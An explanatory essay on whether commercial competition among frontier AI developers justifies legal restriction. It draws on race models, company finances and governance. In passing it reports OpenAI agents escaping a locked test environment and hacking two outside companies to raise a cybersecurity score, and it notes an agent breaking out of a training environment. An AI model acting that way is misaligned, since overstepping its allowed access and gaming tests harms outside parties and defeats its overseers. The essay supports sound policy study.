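# Whether competition between AI companies justifies restricting commercial development of frontier AI

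## The argument for restriction and what it must show

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of private companies build most of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in the United States. These companies compete for customers, investors, researchers and a technical lead. Critics argue that this competition pushes them to build and release powerful systems faster than is safe. Some conclude that the law should restrict commercial development, either by limiting how fast or how far private companies may develop frontier AI or by banning them from developing it.

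The dispute became prominent in American politics in 2026, in part because people inside the companies began to make the critics' case. More than 1,200 employees of leading developers asked the U.S. government to help prepare the means for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026). Some weeks later, on September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no company had made enough progress on monitoring AI systems, or on alignment (getting a system to try to do the right thing by human standards), to continue responsibly "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Pachocki, 2026). That same week, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon left the company rather than contribute to what he called a race with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and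 within nine hours the leaders of three rival companies, Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, had publicly agreed, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Statements like these should be treated with some caution as evidence. Berkowitz noted that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise he would consider their announcements an attempt at "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the firms they regulate. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported OpenAI's account that in September it halted both the training and the testing of its strongest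 models after an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment, "at a real competitive cost". Both sides can cite this episode, because it shows that a single company can stop, at least for a while and after a scare, but that by its own account stopping hurts its competitive position.

### Six premises

The argument that competition justifies restriction has six premises:

1. Being first is worth a great deal to a company and its investors.
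2. The value of being first makes companies less careful.
3. Much of the resulting harm would fall on other people, and it could be catastrophic.
4. Voluntary coordination and lighter rules will not fix the problem.
5. Restriction would reduce the danger rather than move it elsewhere.
6. The gain in safety exceeds the cost of restriction.

Premises 1 to 3 describe a market failure. If they are true, some response is justified, but they do not establish which one. When factories pollute a river because cleaner production would put them behind their rivals, a government has reason to tax the pollution, set a standard, or make the owners pay for the damage, but not yet to close the factories. Premises 4 to 6 must show that AI warrants restriction rather than a milder measure. An opponent can accept everything the critics claim about the race and still reject restriction by denying any one of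 these three premises.

### Why competition could make companies careless

How much being first matters depends on the market. Where ten suppliers can all be profitable, a company that spends three extra months on testing loses roughly three months of sales. In a winner-take-most market, the leading firm gets most of the profit, so a small lead is very valuable and a company that takes the same three months could lose the market to a competitor.

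Critics fear that competition causes a race to the bottom, in which each firm cuts safety because its rivals might, leaving all of them less safe than they would choose jointly. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said in a statement, reprinted in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that competitive pressure by default rewards whichever company or country will move fastest and accept the most risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, says more cautiously that firms investing heavily in reducing risk "may" face a disadvantage. It adds that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. Competition could also cause a race to the top, in which safer practice wins staff, customers or reputation, and rivals copy it. Economic reasoning alone cannot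 settle which effect is stronger in frontier AI.

The usual model of a race to the bottom is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by looking after itself whatever the other does, although both would do better if both held back. Suppose, using numbers chosen only for illustration, that two companies compete for a market worth 10 units of profit. If both are careful, or both are fast, they split it evenly. If only one is fast, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Speed also causes accidents, which cost a fast company 3 units in repairs, lawsuits and lost business.

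| | Company B is careful | Company B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A is careful** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 1, B gets 6 |
| **Company A is fast** | A gets 6, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 5 by being careful and 6 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by being fast. Either way, A gets one unit more by being fast. B faces the same choice, so both go fast and get 2 each, though they would get 5 each if both were careful. This can happen even if neither company is reckless or unusually greedy. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied this model to the leading developers: everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but a developer that slows down alone risks defeat.

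The dilemma depends on its numbers, however. In the example, a company gains 4 units of market by going fast and loses 3 to accidents. If a court or regulator made it bear more of the damage, so that it lost 5 to accidents, care would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Care would also be better if the market were less lopsided. If a fast company won 7 units and a careful rival kept 3, speed would gain only 2 units of market and still lose 3 to accidents. A prisoner's dilemma is therefore a reason to change the payoffs, and a ban is one of several ways to do so. Real companies also compete repeatedly, which gives them chances to reward restraint and punish its absence. Formal race models can include this repetition.

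The table includes only the two companies. An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who takes it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of someone using an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent. The harm falls on the victim and doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. OpenAI disclosed another case in July 2026. Its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Suppose that each fast company in the table also causes 6 units of expected harm to outsiders. If both go fast, they earn 4 units in total and the public loses 12.

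The race and the externality are separate problems with separate remedies, though critics often treat them as one. A company with no rivals would still spend too little on protecting strangers from its products. Two companies that agreed to slow down would choose the pace that suited them, which might still be too fast for everyone else. Ending competition removes the race, but the externality remains unless whoever is left developing AI is held accountable for harm to the people at risk.

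The possibility of catastrophe makes the externality harder to correct. After an ordinary accident, a court can order the company to compensate its victims, and the prospect of paying encourages care. No company could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no added reason to prevent harm beyond what it could afford. The likelihood of such a disaster is a matter of judgment. Curi and colleagues reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. This is his personal estimate, and there are no past cases to check it against.

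### What restriction needs in addition

Whether voluntary coordination and lighter rules would fail depends partly on the law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risk, but that the prospect of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from trying them. If antitrust law is the main obstacle, the government could remove that obstacle without restricting anyone. Changing antitrust policy would help less if the obstacle is commercial, and Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, cites the industry's competing incentives as a reason to doubt that a slowdown will come. Bengio and colleagues find that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on how well these work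 over the long term is limited. They are similarly unsure about liability, which worked in the two-company example, because victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across the developer, the firms that build on its model, and the users.

Restrictions can shift risk elsewhere in several ways. Firms can relocate to countries with looser rules, and foreign rivals can catch up while domestic firms wait. Capabilities can also spread through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. No company or government can recall these models once they have been downloaded. A restriction that halved the risk from American companies would still fail if it raised the risk from other developers by the same amount.

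Restriction can delay benefits, including some that would improve safety. Pachocki, who wants mandatory safety standards, says the best argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defenses against other AI systems. Governments also risk error whether they act early or wait. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench a measure that does not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

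### A scale of restriction

"Restriction" covers measures of very different severity.

| Step | What the law would do | What private companies could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on release | Require a safety test or official approval before a company offers a system to others | Develop any system and use it internally |
| Limits on speed or scale | Cap how fast capabilities may grow, or how large a system a company may train | Develop and sell frontier AI within the cap |
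| Ban above a threshold | Forbid private work beyond a set level of computing power or capability | Develop and sell systems below the threshold |
| Transfer to a public body | Reserve frontier development for one public, international or licensed body | Work behind the frontier, or build products on what the body releases |

Advocates of proposals further down the table have to prove more, because they must show that the lighter measures would fall short. An advocate of a condition on release need only show that voluntary testing falls short, while an advocate of a public monopoly must also show that release conditions, speed limits and thresholds would be inadequate.

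Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Constantin notes that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Under a plan described in Axios' *First look* (2026), the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown". Companies in several countries would continue to develop AI, but over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

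*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new agency has rules in place. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill would require federal approval before companies deployed advanced systems and faces long odds in Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The permanent ban applies to any "person or entity" and doesn't single out companies. It rests on the danger of the technology itself and would make as much sense if there were no commercial race.

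At the most restrictive end, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes the option of a joint public-private project, led by the United States with its allies, to carry out frontier training. People often call such a step nationalization, but The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* points out that the word can obscure as much as it clarifies. Governments can tighten their oversight of a company considerably without taking full control of it.

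Others want private competition to continue for its own sake. OpenAI partly shares this view, despite its call for limits. Its *People must remain in control of the future* credits competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. The Trump administration has largely resisted binding rules, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States cannot pause because China will not.

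### Sale and development, companies and states

A restriction can apply to what a developer sells or to what it builds. The difference matters because the leading companies, as Bengio and colleagues note, have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. The intrusion at Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's own testing, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it. Nor would such a rule cover systems that a company uses to build their successors. Conditions on release can, however, do a good deal to limit misuse by customers. Restricting sales would probably also slow development somewhat by reducing the revenue that pays for it, though a company with patient investors could continue for some time without selling its best system.

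A race between companies also differs from a race between states. A national law can bind every company in the country equally, so none loses ground to a domestic rival by complying, but it cannot bind foreign developers in the same way. Bengio and colleagues write that countries face the same trade-off as companies, and may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow their own industry if they believe others are not doing the same. ControlAI, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, concedes in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that stopping American corporations would not be enough, since Chinese companies such as Alibaba pursue the same goal. For the same reason, Amodei (2026), who favors a slower pace but no ban, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that democracies should slow down by no more than their lead over China. Moving all American frontier work into one public project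 would end the race among American companies but not the race with China.

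## How investors and market structure reward arriving first

The first premise of the case for restriction is that companies and their investors gain a great deal from arriving first. Much of that gain comes from how developers fund their work. A developer must buy or rent computing power long before it has a new model to sell, and its current sales may not cover the bill. Investors make up the difference, and they decide how much to provide based on the company's growth and its position relative to rivals.

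In the final prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public, Anthropic listed about $900.9 billion in commitments for computing power and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within twelve months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). Its revenue for the first nine months of the year rose from $2.5 billion in 2025 to $33.2 billion in 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. Four quarters at that level would bring in about $67 billion, slightly less than the infrastructure payments due in the coming year.

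Anthropic is in no immediate danger of running out of money. It had about $131.7 billion in cash in mid-2026 and had just made its first quarterly operating profit, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese summary of the October filing. But the commitments make waiting more expensive, because a company must pay rent on a data center whether or not a new model is earning money there. It can use the machines to serve older models or do safety research, though it may earn less that way.

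Some of Anthropic's funding comes from its suppliers. The company raised a record $81.3 billion in its November offering, surpassing the $75 billion raised in June by SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic also arranged to sell $26 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners, most of which sell chips or computing power. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it financing to help with the payments, and bought about $1 billion of its shares. A slowdown in training could reduce both such a shareholder's equipment sales and the value of its Anthropic shares.

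Overlapping ownership could also soften the rivalry. Mawson (2026), in *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question*, reports that Microsoft agreed to buy Anthropic shares and receives a fifth of OpenAI's revenue. An investor with a stake in both companies has less to lose if one overtakes the other, but it still gains if both spend more on computing power that it sells.

Developers also compete for capital. When Anthropic initially filed to go public, in a confidential June filing, analysts argued that listing first could be decisive because investors might be unwilling to fund two major AI offerings at once, according to Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. OpenAI, which investors then valued at $852 billion, also filed confidentially that month, CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) reported. OpenAI said that listing might take a while because some of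 its plans were "likely easier as a private company".

### What falling behind costs

OpenAI's annualized revenue, a projection of a year's sales from recent business, was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below what the company had hoped for. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, attributes these figures to the *Wall Street Journal*, whose sources largely blamed the disappointing debut of the company's GPT-6.2 model. OpenAI was also struggling to close a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target.

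| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Revenue, as a yearly rate** | About $67 billion (third quarter of 2026, times four) | $50 billion (end of November 2026) |
| **Revenue growth, second to third quarter** | 45 percent | 50 percent |
| **Latest reported quarterly operating result** | Profit of about $1 billion (second quarter) | Loss of $13.5 billion |
| **Valuation** | $1.5 trillion (November 2026 offering) | $852 billion (June 2026) |

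The two companies calculate revenue differently, so the first row is only a rough comparison. The losses matter more to the incentive to arrive first. A company that loses $13.5 billion in a quarter would use up $20 billion in under five months if it paid all of those losses in cash, though operating losses usually include some non-cash costs, such as employee shares. A company with losses this large has to persuade investors repeatedly, and releasing a strong new model is one of the best ways to persuade them.

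A setback can damage a company's valuation more than its sales. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its yearly revenue, because they expected that revenue to keep growing. If the ratio held, a $1 billion drop in the yearly revenue they expected would cut the company's value by about $22 billion. The ratio would probably fall too, since slower growth gives investors reason to pay less for each dollar of sales.

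This directly affects employees who are paid partly in shares. Fortune (2026) reported in June that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened on the secondary market, where existing shareholders sell to other investors. If that continued, a rival with a rising share price could offer researchers a better deal. But speed does not always help a company keep its staff. Some researchers leave when they think a company is moving too fast, as Coxon did in September.

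However, OpenAI's trouble followed a weak release rather than a late one, which is evidence that customers and investors pay for the best model. They reward speed only when the faster company also has the better product, and a company that releases a disappointing model early can lose sales too. A safety delay is costly when a rival's model is better in the meantime, or when customers expected the delayed model to be the best available.

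Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its capability gains relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). For example, it had delayed pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training) for a new base model by more than a month while it improved protection against theft of the model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company also warned its position on safety could bring "political backlash" or disproportionate regulation. Its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

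Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and they generally do not say how likely each risk is. Anthropic's list is therefore good evidence that the company sees a possible conflict between safety and growth, but weak evidence of how large that conflict is. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to look like a normal business.

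Shareholders also have a limited stake in avoiding a catastrophe, because they can lose what they paid for their shares but do not owe the victims anything more. Insurers normally encourage caution by charging careless companies higher premiums. But Anthropic warned that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, so premiums cannot be expected to reflect the full cost of one.

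### Could one company take most of the market?

The cost of falling behind depends on whether a company can catch up later. Four features of frontier AI could make that hard.

**Fixed costs.** A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. A $10 billion training run would take a fifth of the revenue of a company with $50 billion in sales, but all the revenue of a company with $10 billion. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure fell from 160 percent of its revenue in 2025 to 48 percent in the first half of 2026, which fits this pattern. But serving each customer also takes computing power, so an additional sale costs much more than it does for ordinary software. High fixed costs are a good reason to expect a handful of frontier developers, but they don't explain why there would be only one.

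**Data and distribution.** A company with many users can learn from how they use its models. This advantage has limits, because businesses may object to a developer keeping their data. Mowshowitz lists data retention among the problems with Anthropic's Fable model during its slower third quarter. A company with popular products can add AI to them, which helps established firms such as Google and Microsoft whether or not they arrive first.

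**Switching costs.** A business that has built its software around one model must test and adjust that software before moving to another. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent, meaning that the same customers spent roughly nine times as much as in the previous period. This could be a sign of lock-in, but it could equally mean that customers liked the product and found more uses for it. Anthropic billed about 83 percent of its 2025 revenue by use, and customers who pay this way can usually cut back without waiting for a subscription to end.

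**AI that speeds up AI research.** This is the most important of the four for the argument about restriction. If a better model helps a developer build the next one faster, an early lead could grow. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", so that its AI improves its AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic told investors that its models already write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research.

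Faster AI progress would make a lead of the same length more valuable. Suppose a follower is always three months behind the leader. If capabilities double every year, the leader's system is about 1.2 times as capable as the follower's. If AI research speeds up until capabilities double every month, the same three months make the leader's system eight times as capable. A leader that used its much better product to win more customers, and so more computing power, could then increase its lead in time as well.

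### Evidence that leads do not last

So far, no developer has kept the market to itself. In early June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, largely because of its early focus on business customers, but noted that the lead "could be fleeting". In the third quarter, OpenAI grew slightly faster than Anthropic. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to customers' dislike of several of Anthropic's Opus models and to the quality of OpenAI's Astra. By the end of November, OpenAI's growth had stopped. The advantage shifted more than once in about six months, which would be surprising if customers found switching very difficult. Many customers don't need to switch completely, because they can pay for several models and send each task to whichever handles it best or most cheaply.

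Rivals also copy each other's advances, because researchers change jobs and publish results, and a developer can train its own model on the answers of a competitor's. Open-weight models show this effect. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best of them was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. Once a capable model is free to download, any company with suitable hardware can sell access to it, and competition pushes the price toward the cost of running it. A closed developer can then charge a premium only for what its model does better.

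Benchmark scores may miss differences that matter to customers, and the calculation excludes the stronger systems that developers keep for their own use. If a frontier model is most valuable for building its successor, a company could have an important lead that no comparison of public models would reveal.

A short lag before competitors catch up makes it harder for one company to take the whole market, but it doesn't remove the pressure to hurry. If a new model earns a premium for only three months before cheaper alternatives match it, a three-month delay can cost the company the entire premium. The company then has to release another improved model to earn the next one. Developers in such a market race for a series of smaller prizes instead of the lasting one they would expect in a winner-take-most market. Critics can argue that competition rewards speed in both kinds of market, but the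 stronger claim that losing once means losing for good requires a winner-take-most market.

### What investors believe

If investors believe that one company will eventually win most of the AI market, they will offer the apparent leader far more money than its rivals. Each company will then have reason to release products sooner so that it looks like the leader, even if the investors turn out to be wrong. Their belief can also be partly self-fulfilling, because the company that raises the most money can buy the most computing power.

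We can't tell from valuations whether investors expect both Anthropic and OpenAI to prosper or only one of them to win. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion and OpenAI's $852 billion add up to about $2.35 trillion. Investors could arrive at these valuations because they think both companies will prosper, or because they expect a single winner worth $2.35 trillion and give Anthropic a 64 percent chance of being that winner and OpenAI a 36 percent chance.

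Those prices can also change much faster than the technology does. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they opened the next morning at $111.50, which implied a value of about $2 trillion. They closed at $88.91 a day later. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reported investors' fears of an AI bubble. The European Central Bank estimated that large technology companies had more than $4 trillion in commitments that can act like debt but don't appear on their balance sheets. It drew parallels with earlier bubbles but didn't conclude that AI was in one.

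The choice of remedy depends partly on what drives the race. If the technology itself favors a single winner, the race will outlast any particular group of investors. If the race depends mostly on optimistic expectations, a fall in share prices might slow it without any new law. But a crash would be an unreliable safety measure, because governments could not choose when it happened and companies short of money might cut safety teams before they cut training.

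### What corporate structures can protect

Some developers have tried to protect safety decisions from investors by changing who controls the company. The most common legal form is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors must balance that purpose against the interests of shareholders and of people the company's conduct materially affects.

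This gives directors legal cover to delay a profitable release. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, describes it as protection from lawsuits by angry investors. The effect is smaller than it may seem, because courts in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, already give directors of ordinary companies wide freedom to make business decisions, including decisions to delay a release. Delaware law also lets only shareholders with a sufficiently large stake sue to enforce the balancing duty, so a member of the public whom the company endangers cannot.

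Control over the board is a stronger protection. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors through a special class of shares. The seven co-founders hold a separate share through a joint company. It carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to insulate them from outside shareholders. People who bought shares in November therefore cannot vote the board out for delaying a model.

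The trust's power has limits. When it nominates one particular director, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, a board committee can object and send the decision to an employee vote. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He adds that it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust's members include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, Ben Bernanke, and a national security expert, Richard Fontaine. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the agreement governing the trust was not public as of early October, which made it hard for outsiders to judge how secure the trust's authority was. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders' voting power ends if fewer than three of them remain in their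 joint company for 90 days.

OpenAI's history shows how a company's need for money can change a structure meant to restrain the company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in 2019 created a subsidiary that capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first round. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion but could reduce that to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. That October, OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove directors. Delaware's attorney general also obtained a condition that directors consider only the company's mission when deciding questions of safety and security. This rule is stricter than the balancing duty, but it still relies on directors to apply it against the company's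 commercial interest.

Formal authority can also fail in practice. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal right to dismiss Altman and did so in November 2023, but it could not keep the company running without its staff. Almost all of them threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days.

Funding creates the same problem. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and can provide another $10 billion in financing if Anthropic meets certain conditions. Anthropic's business partners mostly hold shares without votes, but a supplier that can refuse the next loan still has influence. Special shares also don't stop customers from choosing a competitor's model. Such structures give the people in charge more freedom to put safety first, but they must still decide whether to use it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's leaders will not slow development unless the rest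 of the industry does too.

### Would more competitors slow progress?

Some opponents of restriction argue that competition for funding should instead slow everyone down, because frontier AI is expensive and a crowded market divides the available money. Suppose investors have $120 billion to spend and the next generation of models costs $40 billion to build. Two developers could have $60 billion each, which is enough to build it, but six could have only $20 billion each. The six would also waste effort by repeating one another's experiments.

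Some evidence supports the analysts' warning about investors' appetite. OpenAI struggled to raise $20 billion in the same period that Anthropic raised more than four times as much. But OpenAI's losses and flat revenue would have put off investors in any case.

The argument assumes that total investment is fixed and that investors divide it evenly, and neither assumption fits 2026 well. SpaceX and Anthropic together raised more than $156 billion from their public offerings in less than six months. In June, Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. Rivalry seems to have drawn in new money as companies tried to keep up. Investors also gave most of the money to the companies they thought were winning. The best-funded developers set the pace at the frontier, so a shortage of money among the others may do little to slow it.

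A shortage of funding could make a struggling company more dangerous. If the company is likely to fail anyway, its owners have little to lose from a risky release and much to gain if the release succeeds. How the number of firms affects safety, which formal race models examine, is therefore a separate question from how it affects speed. The funding argument also implies that a government that reduced the number of developers without limiting their total spending could speed up frontier development, because the remaining companies could hire the others' researchers and buy their chips.

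## What mathematical models of a race show

A prisoner's dilemma gives each company only two choices, careful or fast. Real developers decide how fast to go and how much to spend on safety, and they face several rivals whose progress they can only partly see. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models that include some of this detail. In each model, they specify what each competitor wants, what it can do and where the danger comes from. Then they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own. This method can prove that certain assumptions lead to a dangerous race, but not that those assumptions are true of frontier AI.

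### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents an early and influential model in which n teams race to build the first AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

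Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for the hostility between teams. A team does not mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, because the AI works with probability s and the team then avoids the loss e. The gain is therefore εse/μ. The cost arises only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. In that case a disaster becomes more likely by ε, so the cost is ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

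s = μ/(en)

The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, teams take full precautions and the probability is zero.

With μ = 1 and maximum hostility, the probability of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving the hostility lowers the probability to zero for two teams and 60 percent for five. More rivals make the race more dangerous because a team's precautions help only if that team wins, and against many rivals it probably won't. The danger falls as μ rises, because when teams differ more in ability, skimping on safety is less likely to change who wins.

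Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. When two fully hostile teams compete with μ = 2, both take full precautions if neither knows any capabilities. The probability of disaster is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if each also knows its rival's. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes fewer precautions to stay ahead.

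Requiring developers to report their progress could make a race more dangerous, but it could also make it safer, since a leader that learns it is far ahead is under less pressure to cut corners. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found two such opposing effects in a model of states racing to build a dangerous military technology. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build trust and reach an agreement.

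More rivals can also make disaster less likely. When each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the probability of disaster is 3 percent for two teams and about 1.3 percent for five.

In the model, each team makes only one decision, so they cannot watch each other and respond. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome, although a real company can cause serious harm without being first.

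### Racing toward an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed.

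When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry as a whole moves faster, because the firms spend more of the pool on speed. This contradicts the argument that more competitors would slow progress by dividing the available money. That argument could still hold if a single training run cost more than any one firm could raise.

Firms may keep racing even when the winner can expect to lose more than it gains from reaching AGI. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation: "Because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out is still exposed to a catastrophe that a rival causes, so it may as well try to win.

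For example, suppose there is a 40 percent chance that AGI causes a catastrophe in which every firm loses 20. Otherwise, the firm that builds it gains 10 and the others gain nothing. The firm that builds it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so every firm would prefer that nobody built it. But a firm that lets a rival build it can expect −8, which is 6 worse, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the prize.

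If the damage from the catastrophe rises from 20 to 200, the winner expects −74 and the loser −80, so the difference is still 6. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives the same result for the timing of deployment. The risk appears in every player's payoff and cancels out, so it deters nobody, however large it is. This holds only if some rival is certain to finish and the danger is the same whoever does. If a firm's withdrawal would make the catastrophe less likely, the firm has a reason to withdraw, and that reason grows with the damage.

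Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size above which firms expect to lose rather than gain from reaching AGI. In their model, a government limit on each firm's resources, such as computing power, always delays AGI. Above the critical size, the limit also makes AGI less dangerous when it arrives. Below that size, it makes AGI more dangerous, because firms that expect to gain from AGI would have spent some of the lost resources on safety.

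A cap on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few developers. Whether it would depends on whether the real industry is smaller than the critical size, which depends partly on how likely AGI is to cause a catastrophe, and that likelihood is disputed. Even in a small market, a government might accept the added danger if it could use the delay to prepare. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress.

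The economists also find that one firm can sometimes slow its rivals by credibly committing to a slower and safer approach, and that all of them can end up better off. A firm facing a slower rival needs less speed to keep the same chance of winning. A promise isn't credible if the company can drop it when a rival pulls ahead. A cautious public project could have a similar effect on private firms, according to UChicago Harris.

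Bueno de Mesquita also concludes that companies may ask for regulation because common rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. This complicates Sacks's charge of regulatory capture against OpenAI and Anthropic, since a rule can serve a company's interests and also reduce the danger to everyone else.

### A contest with a shared hazard

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much faster labs would advance AI when competing than under a common rule, a limit that binds every developer equally. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable, and keeps that share constant throughout the period. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the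 rest serves customers. The danger of losing control of AI rises with capability and with the speed of each advance, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates.

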